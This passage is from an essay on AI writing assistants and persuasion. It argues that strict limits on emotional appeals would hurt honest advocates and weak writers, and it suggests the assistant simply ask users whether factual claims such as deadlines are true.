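Strict limits on persuasive writing would also take help away from people with good reasons to persuade. Advocates present one side and often want readers to feel angry about an injustice. Health campaigns try to frighten smokers with the real effects of smoking. Akbulut and colleagues include appeals to fear among their eight cues, so a rule against all eight would stop an honest warning about lung cancer as well as the guilt-inducing letter.

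This drawback may be smaller than it seems for appeals to guilt and fear, because conversations that used them changed fewer minds. But campaigns have other reasons to mention frightening facts, such as informing people who need to know them.

Any rule that keeps a draft close to the user's own text would hurt weak writers most, because AI changed the impression they made far more than it did for strong writers. A consumer who can't explain a billing error clearly may lose a refund she is owed. A large firm can pay a copywriter instead, and a determined scammer can use an open-source model that has no limits.

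Those who favour limits can reply that polishing text helps liars too, but an assistant can't refuse to correct liars' grammar without refusing everyone.

An easier option would be for the assistant to ask the fundraiser whether the Friday deadline is real before writing about it. She could still lie, but she would have to do so outright. People in the die-rolling experiments cheated less when they had to spell out the dishonest instruction, so the question might stop some people who would otherwise have let the assistant exaggerate for them. Answering would take an honest fundraiser a few seconds. It is not yet known whether asking would work with real persuaders, but it would be fairly easy to test.
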